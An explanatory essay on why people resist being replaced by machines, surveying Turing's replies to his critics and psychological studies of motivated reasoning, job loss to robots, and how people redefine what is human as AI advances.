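# Why people resist being replaced by machines: self-protective reasoning and considered objections

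## What does being replaced by machines mean, and when is an objection self-protective?

Replacement, in the debate over intelligent machines, means machines taking over what humans do or are. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) treated machines as a species that could evolve past its makers. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the theoretical groundwork for the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, repeated Butler's forecast in 1951. Many people dislike the idea of being replaced, and they give very different reasons. Turing suspected that the dislike often came first and the reasons afterwards. Judging whether he was right requires knowing what a person expects to lose and how the wish to keep it influenced their thinking.

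### Four things a person can lose

Being replaced by machines can mean losing at least four things: a job, humans' standing as the most capable beings, control of the future, or existence. An objection to one of these losses often doesn't apply to another.

A translator whose agency switches to software may object that she can no longer pay her rent. A generous pension would resolve that objection, but not the objection of a reader who minds that the best current translator of Proust is a machine.

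In chess, humans have lost only standing to machines. No human can now beat the best chess programs, and anyone who thought of the game as a summit of human intellect has reason to regret that. But professionals still play for prize money, and chess programs have no power over people. The regret is no reason to expect machines to cause unemployment, let alone to conquer us.

In a BBC talk of May 1951, Turing described a case in which humans lose standing but keep control. Even if humans could keep thinking machines in their place by cutting the electricity whenever it mattered, he said, they would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. An objection to losing control is different. If machines decide what happens next, humans can no longer correct a mistake, including a mistake about how well the machines would treat them. That objection does not apply to a country that votes to automate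 its factories and could vote to stop.

Objections to human extinction, such as that people would die or that no children would come after them, do not apply to a world where machines do all the work and humans live on in comfort. These objections also differ from one another, since someone who objects only to killing would have no complaint if the population dwindled to nothing because each generation had fewer children. Successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity, concerns control and existence, so a person can reject it completely and still welcome the end of paid work.

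The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists similar fears about thinking machines: humans would lose their best reason for believing themselves superior, machines that think better might supplant them, and machines might dominate them by enslaving or exterminating them. The fear of domination combines loss of control with loss of existence, which are different because enslaved people still exist.

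A related term, human obsolescence, means that machines do everything that anyone relies on humans for at least as well as humans do, so nobody needs humans to do it. Humans would then lose standing and probably most jobs. Whether they would also lose control or cease to exist depends on who holds power afterwards, which the definition doesn't specify.

### What the objector may be protecting

People who object to a machine may cite one loss while protecting something else. A radiologist who warns that diagnostic software will miss tumours is talking about patients, but she may be protecting a material interest, such as her salary or the value of training she has already paid for. She may also be protecting her self-worth, which depends on seeing herself as someone with a skill that took fifteen years to develop. A guaranteed salary would not protect that. Her brother, who sells insurance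 and has never read a scan, may dislike the same software because he wants to protect the standing of humans as a group and does not want anything to see better than they can.

Psychologists use the term "identity threat" for cases where a person senses that something undermines what makes them, or their group, valuable or distinct. The radiologist's pride and her brother's loyalty to the species are both matters of identity in this sense, but her salary is not. The difference matters in practice because money can replace a lost salary, while it is much less clear what could compensate for the other losses.

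Reasoning is self-protective when the wish to protect one's income, self-worth or group, rather than the evidence, shapes the conclusion. A person can have something to lose without reasoning this way. The radiologist has a salary at stake whatever she concludes about the software, but she might have reached the same conclusion if she had been independently wealthy.

### How a wish gets into an argument

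Self-protective reasoning is one kind of motivated reasoning, the process by which a desired conclusion influences which evidence a person seeks, believes or doubts. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the research and proposed an explanation of how this influence works. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

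On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search memory for facts and rules that support it, and if they find too few, they combine what they have into new supporting beliefs. A student who wants to believe that she will do well remembers more of her past successes than of her failures, and may work out a theory of why somebody with her temperament is bound to succeed. She keeps the conclusion only if she can build a case that holds up. Kunda notes that strong arguments often force people to accept things they would rather not.

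The student does not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. The illusion makes self-protective reasoning hard to recognize by appearance, because people who reason this way offer arguments they sincerely believe. A translator who honestly asks herself whether she is biased against translation software will find a respectable case against it and no sign of the wish that led her to it.

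People's wishes also affect how they judge outside evidence, and they examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the classic test of this in 1992, and Decision Science News carries an account of it by the psychologist Dan Gilbert. Volunteers tested their own saliva with a strip of paper that they believed would reveal an enzyme deficiency. Some believed a colour change meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The volunteers for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before they accepted the result.

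In a companion experiment, the volunteers judged a student by turning over cards with information about him until they felt ready to decide. Those who liked him kept turning over cards, looking for a reason to say something nice about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

No volunteer in either experiment acted unreasonably, since it is sensible to give a test strip another minute or to read one more card. The bias is in the difference between the groups, and nobody could have seen it by watching a single person. Likewise, if the translator accepts a report of the software's mistakes without scrutiny but searches the methods section of a favourable report for flaws, her bias is in the difference between the two readings, even if the flaws she finds are real.

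Kunda recounts a serious rival explanation from critics in the 1970s, who argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be reinterpreted without any motive. On their account, people drew the flattering conclusion because their existing beliefs made it more plausible. This criticism partly applies to the saliva experiment. Healthy volunteers presumably expect to be healthy, so a strip that indicated illness was surprising as well as unwelcome, and a surprising result deserves a second look. Edwards and Smith (1996) also described uneven scrutiny as an effect of prior belief, in which people take arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and examine the ones that do not. Someone who has thought for thirty years that machines cannot write good poetry will examine a counterexample line by line, even if they have nothing to lose by being wrong. Uneven scrutiny by itself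 is therefore weak evidence of self-protection. It becomes stronger evidence if people with the same prior beliefs but less to lose scrutinize less.

Kunda also gathered evidence that people reason better when they expect to have to justify their reasoning. In a simulated murder trial run by Philip Tetlock, participants who knew they would have to justify their views gave less undue weight to whatever they had read first, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. As Kunda points out, though, the participants in such studies had no verdict they wanted to reach. It is therefore an open question how much expecting to justify herself would improve the reasoning of a translator who needs the income from her job.

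### The cause of a belief and the reasons for it

The word "because" can introduce either the cause of a belief or a reason for it. Suppose the radiologist believes that the software misses tumours because her salary depends on it, and also because the software missed nine tumours out of a hundred in a trial at her hospital. Her salary would be the cause, since it explains how she came to hold the belief, and we would find that out by studying her. The nine missed tumours are a reason because they bear on whether the belief is true, which we would check by studying the software.

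Both statements can be correct at once, so an objection can be both self-protective and considered. An objection is considered if a person can state and test the reasons for it, and if it would be just as strong for someone with nothing to lose. "Considered" describes the support for an objection, while "self-protective" describes how someone arrived at it. The radiologist may have been protecting herself when she arrived at an objection that a retired colleague or a patient would find just as good. Or she may have reached a poor objection by misreading the trial, without any self-protective motive.

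People who accuse an opponent of bias usually want to discredit the opponent's belief by pointing to what caused it. Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for the explicit argument that a belief lacks support because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.

### Turing on the motives of his critics

Turing explained resistance to thinking machines by motive well before psychologists ran the experiments above. "Intelligent Machinery", his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, lists five objections to the idea that machines could be intelligent. The first is an unwillingness to admit that mankind can have any rivals in intellectual power. Turing thought this was as common among intellectual people as among others, since "they have more to lose". The second is a religious belief that building such machines would be "Promethean irreverence", a theft of powers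 that belong to God.

He called both objections "purely emotional" and said that they did not really need refuting. He thought that little anyone could say would prevail against them, though actually producing the machines would probably have some effect. He still offered something like an argument, which was that being superseded by another animal species is almost as disagreeable a prospect as being superseded by machines, and nobody disputes that it is possible in theory. So finding an outcome disagreeable is no reason to think it impossible.

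Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether an interrogator exchanging typed messages could tell a machine from a person. One objection he considered, which he called "Heads in the Sand", is that thinking machines would have "too dreadful" consequences, so it is best to hope and believe that no machine can think. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of "us" who think about the matter at all. He added that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would like it best if humans were *necessarily* superior, because then they could never lose their commanding position. This would explain why a frightened person looks for proof that machines can never think, since a list of things machines cannot do yet offers no security.

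He replied that the argument was not substantial enough to require refutation. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and he suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing's offer of consolation is a fair response to the claim that machines cannot think, because "it would be dreadful" gives no support to "it cannot happen". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who took the same fears seriously, and accepted that thinking machines are possible, might well see them as a reason to stop trying to build any. Consolation does not answer that person. Turing also first found the feeling as common among intellectuals as among others, then, without evidence, expected it to be "quite strong" in them because they value thinking more highly and base their belief in human superiority on it. This is a plausible guess about a group he knew well.

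Turing answered the other objections with arguments, even where he suspected a feeling behind them, so the paper does more than diagnose motives. He connected the popularity of the theological objection, that God gives souls only to humans, with the wish to be superior. He still answered it in theological terms, arguing that it limits God's omnipotence, since God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine if He saw fit.

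Turing gave the mathematical objection his most careful treatment. Results in logic by Kurt Gödel, Turing himself and others show that for any machine of the relevant type, there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Some concluded that the human mind is superior. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human mind free of such limits. He admitted that catching a machine in an error gives "a certain feeling of superiority" and called the feeling genuine, but he thought humans give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased about it. He added that another machine might answer the question the first could not, so outdoing one machine cannot show that a human is cleverer than all machines together.

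People can be wrong about machines for reasons that have nothing to do with pride or self-protection. Turing thought this was true of those who say that a machine will never be kind, have a sense of humour, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He put their view down to induction from a poor sample. They have seen thousands of machines, all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and they conclude that machines must be like that, just as an English child might decide that everybody speaks English.

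Turing also remarked that people who raise the mathematical objection would mostly accept his test as a basis for discussion, while believers in the theological and "Heads in the Sand" objections "would probably not be interested in any criteria". This remark is more useful than the joke about souls because we can ask critics what would change their minds.

In his 1951 radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing predicted that success in building thinking machines would meet great opposition from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job". He said they were probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to keep one's intelligence up to the standard set by the machines. This is odd reassurance, since it is hard to see who would pay for the effort, and it is hard to tell how far he was joking. He added that the machines would probably not take long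 "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage one should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. Turing therefore offered a reply to intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but agreed with those who feared the loss of human control.

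## Do people object more when their own job is at stake?

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people would rather see a stranger lose a job to another human than to a robot, but would rather lose their own job to a robot. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if fear for one's own job drove opposition to machines, as Turing thought it would among intellectuals.

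### The preference reversal

*Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, reports on 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. In the basic scenario, a firm has to cut costs and can replace its employees with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to judge the firm's choice as outsiders or to imagine being an employee about to lose their job, according to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019).

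In *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, Reynolds (2019) reports that 67% of the outsiders in the initial studies preferred that the firm replace its staff with other humans. Only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job preferred a human replacement. The online magazine Big Think gives figures of 62% and 37% for one study with 300 participants.

The difference of 27 percentage points suggests that perspective changed the answer for at least a quarter of the participants. It may have made no difference for many others, since a third of the outsiders preferred robots and two in five of those who imagined losing their own job still preferred a human.

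The researchers also asked how sad, frustrated or angry each kind of replacement would make people, and found the same reversal. Participants felt more negative about other people losing their jobs to robots than to humans, but more negative about losing their own job to a human than to a robot.

Unlike in the saliva experiment, prior beliefs can't explain the difference between the groups. The researchers assigned the perspectives at random, so the two groups would on average have held the same beliefs about robots before they read the scenario. Having something to lose did change people's preferences, but it made them more favorable to the machine.

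Nobody in the scenario could keep the job, however, so the answers show only which replacement people dislike less. A worker who would rather lose her job to a robot than to another person may still object to both. Imagining a job loss is also different from suffering one, though TUM reports the same effects among people who had recently become unemployed. The researchers also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, about a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon. According to Big Think, these workers also preferred being replaced by robots.

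### Pride and income pull in opposite directions

Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to what they call self-threat, a threat to a person's sense of their own worth. People compare themselves less with machines than with other people. A cashier who loses her job to another cashier may conclude that her manager thinks the other cashier is better at it. If a self-checkout machine replaces her, she doesn't have to conclude anything about how she compares with other cashiers.

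Participants also felt less self-threat when they imagined losing their job to a person who relied on technology such as AI. Presumably they could credit the tool instead of the person using it.

Participants, however, saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future than human replacements. Puntoni, quoted in Rotterdam School of Management (2019), attributes this to people realising that the gap between their abilities and a robot's may be permanent. A cashier who loses her job to another person can apply at the shop next door, but if a machine can do her work, that shop will probably buy one too. This fear is a prediction about the labour market that an economist with a secure job could test.

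According to the Boston University summary, participants felt the threat to their self-worth more strongly than the economic worry. So most of those who imagined losing their own job chose the replacement that people generally expected to hurt their future income more.

Outsiders have no self-worth at stake in the choice, so they understandably weigh it differently. They may also reason that somebody still earns a wage if the firm hires a human. This may make their objection to robots more considered than the preference for robots among people who imagined losing their own job, whether or not the participants had it in mind.

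In these experiments, pride made robots more acceptable and worry about income made them less acceptable. This is a problem for the simple explanation that people resist machines to protect their pride. If the cashier objects to the self-checkout machine and we suspect she is protecting herself, her wage is a more likely motive than her self-esteem.

But the cashier's pride comes from comparing herself with other cashiers. We can learn little from the scenarios about pride in the human species, the kind the radiologist's brother feels, or about work that someone regards as central to who they are. A novelist might admire a better novelist and still hate the idea of a machine writing novels at all.

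How much it hurts to lose a job to a machine may also depend on how humanlike the machine is. *Robot anthropomorphism and job insecurity* (2023), by Phyllis Xue Wang, Sara Kim and Minki Kim, examines the role of social comparison. A University of Hong Kong summary of the paper recommends that managers make robots less humanlike and teach employees how robots differ from humans. If people compare themselves with humanlike machines, software that chats and jokes with colleagues might hurt a worker's pride more than an industrial arm would. Granulo and colleagues published their results in 2019, before such software was common in offices.

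### Job insecurity around robots

A robot may threaten people's self-worth, even if less than a human rival does. In *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (2022), Yam, Tang and colleagues examined whether working near robots, or just reading about them, makes people feel less secure in their jobs.

In one experiment with 343 working parents of students at a university in Singapore, some parents read an article about robots in business, some read about advanced robots with no mention of business, and some read about work culture. Those who read about robots in business reported more job insecurity than the other two groups, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. When asked to choose one of five online services to answer questions about, 36 parents in that group picked career services, compared with 19 in each of the other groups.

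The article about robots outside business had no effect on job insecurity, so a general dislike of robots doesn't explain the result. The parents responded to information about work, which is reasonable. They may still have overreacted, since an article about robots in business gives little information about any particular reader's job.

Yam and colleagues also compared 185 metropolitan areas in the United States. In areas with more industrial robots per worker, people searched Google more for job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed, although unemployment was no higher there. Robot density accounted for only about 5% of the variation in searches. The researchers acknowledge that people also visit job sites because they dislike their current job or want to try something new.

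In India, 118 engineers at a car manufacturer answered three short surveys a day for ten working days. On days when robots did or assisted with more of their work, they reported less burnout and less rudeness to colleagues overall, and rated their own performance higher. They also felt less secure in their jobs on those days, and this insecurity was linked to more burnout and rudeness, which cancelled part of the benefit. So the same engineer can find that a robot improves her day and worry that it will take her job. The trade publication Carrier Management reported that working with industrial robots "was linked to greater reports of burnout", which is misleading because it leaves out the overall decrease.

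### What self-affirmation changes

In their last experiment, Yam and colleagues recruited 400 full-time employees and tested self-affirmation, an exercise in which people write about values that matter to them. Half read the article about robots in business, and the other half read a travel article. Everyone then ranked 11 values and characteristics, such as a sense of humour or relations with friends and family. Some wrote a few sentences about why their top value mattered to them, while the rest wrote about why their eighth-ranked value might matter to an average college student.

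| | Wrote about their own top value | Wrote about a value for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Read about robots in business | 3.31 | 4.24 |
| Read a travel article | 2.83 | 3.02 |

Without self-affirmation (a few sentences about friendship or humour), the robot article raised average job insecurity by 1.22 points. With it, the article raised insecurity by only 0.48 points, roughly 60% less.

Those sentences contained no information about robots or anyone's employer. If the employees' insecurity had been purely a forecast of whether they would keep their jobs, writing about friendship should not have changed it. This suggests that part of the insecurity came from a threatened sense of self-worth. The result is some of the best evidence that reactions to machines at work have a self-protective component, but it comes from one online experiment. Yam and colleagues measured the employees' insecurity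 and did not ask them whether firms should use robots.

The experiment also doesn't show which group judged the risk more accurately. Writing about their own values may have helped employees judge their prospects more calmly, or it may have made them complacent about a real risk. Yam leans toward thinking the fears are excessive. He told Carrier Management that robots did not seem to be taking over many jobs yet in the United States, "so a lot of these fears are rather subjective".

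The evidence from the metropolitan areas supports this only weakly. An area's unemployment rate can stay the same while particular workers lose good jobs and take worse ones. The data also covered industrial robots between 2010 and 2015, so they don't show how much a translator or an accountant should worry about AI today.

Yam and colleagues recommend that managers encourage self-affirmation when they introduce robots. Fuchs, who co-wrote the study of job replacement, says in the TUM press release that teaching new skills to people who have lost a job to a robot matters more than boosting their self-esteem. The recommendations are compatible, because Yam's employees still had their jobs and were worrying about the future, while Fuchs was talking about people who had already lost theirs. But self-affirmation is a poor remedy for anyone whose fear is correct, because an employee who feels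 calmer after writing about her sense of humour may be less likely to retrain in time.

### Rank within a firm

If economic interest shapes attitudes to machines, people who stand to gain should like them more than people who stand to lose. Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, looked for this pattern in reviews on Glassdoor, a website where more than 12 million employees have anonymously described the pros and cons of their workplaces. The reviews include job titles, which the researchers used to estimate each reviewer's rank. Their strictest comparisons were between employees in the same firm, year and occupation.

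Senior employees mentioned AI more often than junior employees did among the pros of their workplace. They also wrote about it more positively, focused more on gains to pursue, and connected it with business strategy, innovation and productivity. Junior employees wrote about it more negatively, focused more on losses to avoid, and connected it with skills, careers, workplace culture and relations with colleagues. Rank explained at least as much of the variation in how often people mentioned AI as their occupation's exposure to it did.

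Keum and Wang argue that the difference reflects power. Senior managers decide whether and how to use AI, so they can use it in their own work and also to replace their subordinates' work. In a law firm, for example, a junior lawyer may have the same software as a senior partner, but only the partner can decide that the firm needs fewer junior lawyers.

This fits the idea that people's attitudes follow their interests, but that idea applies to supporters as well as critics. If we discount a junior analyst's worries because she could lose her job, we should also discount her director's enthusiasm because he could earn a bonus. His position may also keep him from learning what his staff think. In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Keum and Wang cite, 76% of executives believed that employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31% of employees were.

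Rank also affects what people know. Keum and Wang cite several studies that link the adoption of AI to declines in junior employment and entry-level hiring. A junior analyst who worries about her career may be responding to good evidence that her director has less reason to notice. The reviews are consistent with both this explanation and self-protection. Keum and Wang make no causal claims, and their data come only from employees who chose to post a review.

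### From job insecurity to political opposition

Someone who fears losing her job to a machine doesn't necessarily want the government to restrict it. Yam and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig titled *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. This links economic exposure to voting, but it doesn't show that these voters oppose robots, because a factory worker who is worse off due to automation may blame immigration or foreign competition instead.

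Fuchs suggests that employee representatives may respond less strongly to job losses from automation than to those from other causes, such as outsourcing. This would make sense if unions act on the feelings of displaced workers, who find it more hurtful to lose a job to another person than to a machine. But Keum and Wang found that references to outsourcing and older kinds of automation varied with rank much as references to AI did. Employees in their data may have cared more about who held power over the change than about whether a person or a machine took over the work.

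Most people are also outsiders in political decisions about automation. In a vote on driverless lorries, for example, few voters would be lorry drivers. If the preference reversal carries over to politics, many people who don't drive lorries would dislike seeing robots replace the drivers. Having a job at risk could then be a poor predictor of who opposes automation, even if the workers at risk are the most anxious about it. This is a conjecture, since preferring one kind of replacement to another is different from supporting a law. A survey could test it by asking drivers and other voters whether they would ban driverless lorries, and whether their answer would change if every driver received full pay until retirement.

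### When work loses its meaning before the job disappears

A worker who keeps her job and her salary may still lose something when a machine can do her work. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested one version of this idea in representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants read that many people drink too little water and helped evaluate three slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half the participants read that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI-powered marketing software had.

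At the end, the researchers invited participants to suggest their own slogan. About 26% did so overall. The AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13% of the average. Dutch participants accounted for most of this effect, with a drop of more than four points. In the United States, the drop was less than one point and not statistically significant, although the difference between the countries was not significant either.

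Before and after evaluating the slogans, participants also rated how meaningful they found the task. The AI label reduced their sense of meaning by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, an effect the researchers could detect only by combining the data from both countries.

Nobody's income was at stake in this experiment, so protecting a livelihood can't explain the result. Participants also don't seem to have thought the software had done the job better. They trusted the AI less than the professional to write a good slogan, and they rated the same slogans slightly lower when they believed AI had written them. Someone who thinks the existing slogans are poor has more reason to offer another. The AI label may have made people feel that a human contribution was less welcome or less worthwhile. It may also have made the campaign look cheap, and people may not have wanted to spend time on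 a project that hadn't paid a writer.

Nikolova and colleagues discuss an experiment by Abel and Johnson that had a contrasting result. In it, 654 Americans read the same short story, some believing that a human had written it and others that ChatGPT had. Participants could then transcribe text to read the ending, and those who thought the story was by ChatGPT transcribed about 19% more words. That figure covers only the people who chose to continue, and transcribing text is a different kind of effort from volunteering an idea. Still, the two results together give little support to a general claim that AI discourages effort.

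*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to show how such a loss could matter at work. Besides their pay, the workers in the model value producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on them. A credible machine alternative takes away some of the second satisfaction, even if the firm never installs the machine. The firm has to make up for the lost meaning with higher pay if wages adjust fully, but workers bear some of the loss if wages adjust only partly.

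In the model, the loss of meaning can also make automation more likely, because it makes human work less valuable compared with the machine. A developer may therefore profit from demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it to anyone, since the demonstration creates demand partly by making the human alternative worse. Gans calls this a "meaning externality", where an externality is a harm to people outside a transaction. Developing the machine can then be profitable and still leave society worse off. Publicity alone weakens the human work without the improvement in output that a better machine brings.

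The model assumes that workers care about being needed, so it doesn't establish how much they care. The slogan experiment gives a rough idea of the effect of a label alone, because the label changed who had supposedly done the work but not the quality of the work. The effect on meaning was small, but participants spent only a few minutes on a task they had never done before. A person who has spent fifteen years learning to read scans might have much more meaning to lose.

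Suppose the radiologist's hospital buys software that reads every scan as well as she does, but keeps her on at the same salary. Her patients' diagnoses used to depend on her, as she believed, but they no longer do. She has become obsolete in one part of her life while keeping her job, and her sense of loss doesn't rest on a mistake about the software. In Gans's model, a high enough salary could compensate her for this loss. Whether it could in practice depends on how far money was her reason for doing the work.

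## Do people redefine what is human when machines catch up?

Pride in the human species depends on comparing humans with everything else. The job-loss experiments did not examine this comparison, but psychologists have studied it by asking people what they consider essential to being human. If machines threaten that pride, people might protect it by changing their answers.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began talking about this idea while AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, was beating the world's best players. As Simmons reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they noticed that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and steered the conversation towards what AI couldn't yet do.

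### Two meanings of "AI effect"

AI researchers have long used the term "AI effect" to complain that their critics stop calling an ability intelligent once a program has it. Monin says that after each new advance he heard, "that's not real intelligence, it's just mimicry and pattern matching". He objects that humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts.

Santoro and Monin used the name for a different reaction in *The AI Effect* (2023). They found that people who read about advances in AI rate the traits that machines lack as more essential to being human. This finding is about how people describe themselves, while the researchers' older complaint is about how people judge a machine's achievement. The radiologist's brother would show only the newer effect if he conceded that the software reads scans intelligently but decided that compassion is what really makes people human.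 If he said instead that reading scans never took much intelligence, he would be doing what the researchers complained of.

### Which traits people call essential

Santoro and Monin listed 20 attributes, ten they thought humans share with AI and ten they thought were distinctive to humans.

| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
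| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognizing faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the division, they asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each of the 20 attributes. Participants rated humans higher on all of them, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

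In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

Santoro and Monin ran three more experiments, bringing the total to 5,111 participants. One tested whether the effect came from thinking of a nonhuman thing in human terms, and another whether participants were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, participants read no article about AI and only learned that it was improving. Monin says the ratings of distinctive attributes rose every time the researchers mentioned advances in AI.

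The researchers had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes they share with AI, but this did not happen. Participants who read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as those who read about trees did, so they were not protecting human pride by devaluing what machines can do.

The article may have changed what people compared humans with, without involving their pride. Someone who has just read about Paris may describe London differently from someone who has just read about a fishing village. But this explanation also predicts lower ratings for logic and language after the AI article, because these attributes distinguish humans from trees but not from AI. Those ratings didn't drop, which is a problem for both explanations. The result leaves open whether people felt threatened or were merely reminded of things they already valued.

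In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. Many people have since used chatbots that make jokes and seem to have a personality, so some attributes might move from the second column to the first in a new survey. The researchers ask whether people will get used to such advances or keep finding new ways to set themselves apart.

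### When people downgrade what machines can do

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports experiments with 920 participants in China, in which people downgraded agency after reading that machines have it. Agency is the capacity to think and act, which includes planning and communication. In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. All of them then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans").

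The average rating was 4.65 among people who had read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing, and 5.20 among those who had read about limited robots. The researchers attribute the drop to a wish to keep humans distinct. If machines can think, people can preserve that distinction by deciding that thinking matters less to being human.

In the second experiment, with 350 participants, the article about capable robots again lowered the ratings. It also increased agreement with statements such as "the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines", which the researchers used to measure perceived threat to human distinctiveness. In the third, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency or that it was not, because the underlying mechanisms differ. The first group rated agency less essential for humans, though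 the difference was only just statistically significant. Neither experiment changed the ratings for capacities such as desire, personality and emotion.

These results are hard to interpret because participants rated whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots. People who learn that ChatGPT plans and communicates well have a reason to move their ratings towards the middle, even if they value human planning as much as ever. A person can also believe that the boundary has blurred without feeling threatened by it. In the third experiment, the researchers changed that belief by telling participants what robots' behaviour shows, and participants may have changed their ratings simply because they believed what they read.

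The researchers suggest that Santoro and Monin found no such drop because the attributes they listed as shared by humans and machines included computation and detecting sounds. People have long expected machines to do these things and may never have thought of them as especially human. This explanation is plausible for detecting sounds but less so for using language, which is also on the list.

### Art with an AI label

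Many people consider creativity an especially human ability. In *Defending Humankind* (2023), Millet and colleagues showed people artworks and varied whether the label credited a human or AI. People liked the same work less, found it less creative and felt less awe if they believed AI had made it. The difference was larger among people who believed more strongly that only humans can be creative.

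Millet and colleagues interpret this as people defending a worldview in which humans are special. The link with belief in human uniqueness fits that interpretation, but it would also appear if nobody were defending anything. Someone who believes that only humans can be creative will conclude that a picture isn't creative once they learn that software made it, even if they wouldn't mind giving up that belief. The saliva experiment had the same weakness.

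The label may also give people information they reasonably care about. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* reports that audiences look for signs of effort in a work of art, an intention behind each formal choice, and perceptible traces of the artist's hand. It connects these traces with a belief that physical contact passes something of a person into an object. A collector who wants a drawing because a particular person made it has reason to be disappointed on learning that nobody did, just as she would if an autograph turned out to be printed. A patient has no such reason to object to a machine-made scan report, because patients want the report only for its accuracy. The art experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether people are biased when they judge a machine's competence.

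### Seeing other people as more like machines

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) mostly found that encountering a humanlike machine made people think less highly of other humans, which suggests that people don't always react to such machines by defending the species.

In one experiment, 280 people read an article about AI that ended by describing either machines that respond to emotions with remarkable empathy or the limits of machines' emotional understanding. They then placed AI agents and a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a mature human being. The ending about empathetic machines raised AI's average rating from 27 to 41 and lowered the stranger's from 83 to 78.

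These participants also read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, which they might win in a draw. About 65% of those who had read about empathetic machines chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In another experiment, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service and could then give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the human staff. About 37% gave if the assistant adapted to customers' emotional needs, compared with about 50% if it only summarized their information.

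Kim and McGill explain this by a process called assimilation. Thinking about a politician involved in a scandal makes people trust politicians in general less, because they treat that politician as an example of the group. Similarly, people treat a machine that seems to have feelings as a kind of person, though a poor example of one, and this lowers their average view of people.

This explanation predicts that a machine too strange to count as an example would have the opposite effect. To test this, Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour, assuming that dancing looks more emotional. When the description gave the robot ordinary abilities, people who saw it dance rated humans in general as less fully human than people who saw it do parkour did. The dehumanization scores were 3.32 for dancing and 2.99 for parkour on a seven-point scale.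 When the description added infrared and X-ray vision, the result reversed, with scores of 2.83 for dancing and 3.16 for parkour.

They also considered a motivated explanation, in which people who feel threatened by a machine degrade others to restore their own sense of worth. In the video experiment, they asked participants how far they agreed that the robot lessened the value of human existence, and the pattern remained after they accounted for the answers. In an earlier experiment, people who saw the robot dance were more willing to support treating workers badly, for example by replacing factory meals with shakes, than those who saw it do parkour, but they did not report a stronger desire for power. These results do not support the motivated explanation, though people may not recognize or admit that they feel threatened.

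In an experiment with 651 people, a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions made people see others as slightly less human. A program that diagnosed illness from medical scans did not, so a machine's intellectual abilities were not enough to produce the effect. If this carries over to the radiologist's hospital, a chatbot that comforts patients might make them see her as less human, but the software that reads her scans should not.

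Kim and McGill's results are compatible with Santoro and Monin's because the two pairs of researchers asked different questions. A person can consider love essential to being human and still think that the average stranger doesn't have much of it. Kim and McGill also suggest that robots that look very human, which they deliberately left out of their studies, might threaten people's human identity and lead people to attribute more humanity to one another. The reaction to a machine may therefore depend on how humanlike it is, and the experiments so far cover only part of that range.

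### Rating one's own mind

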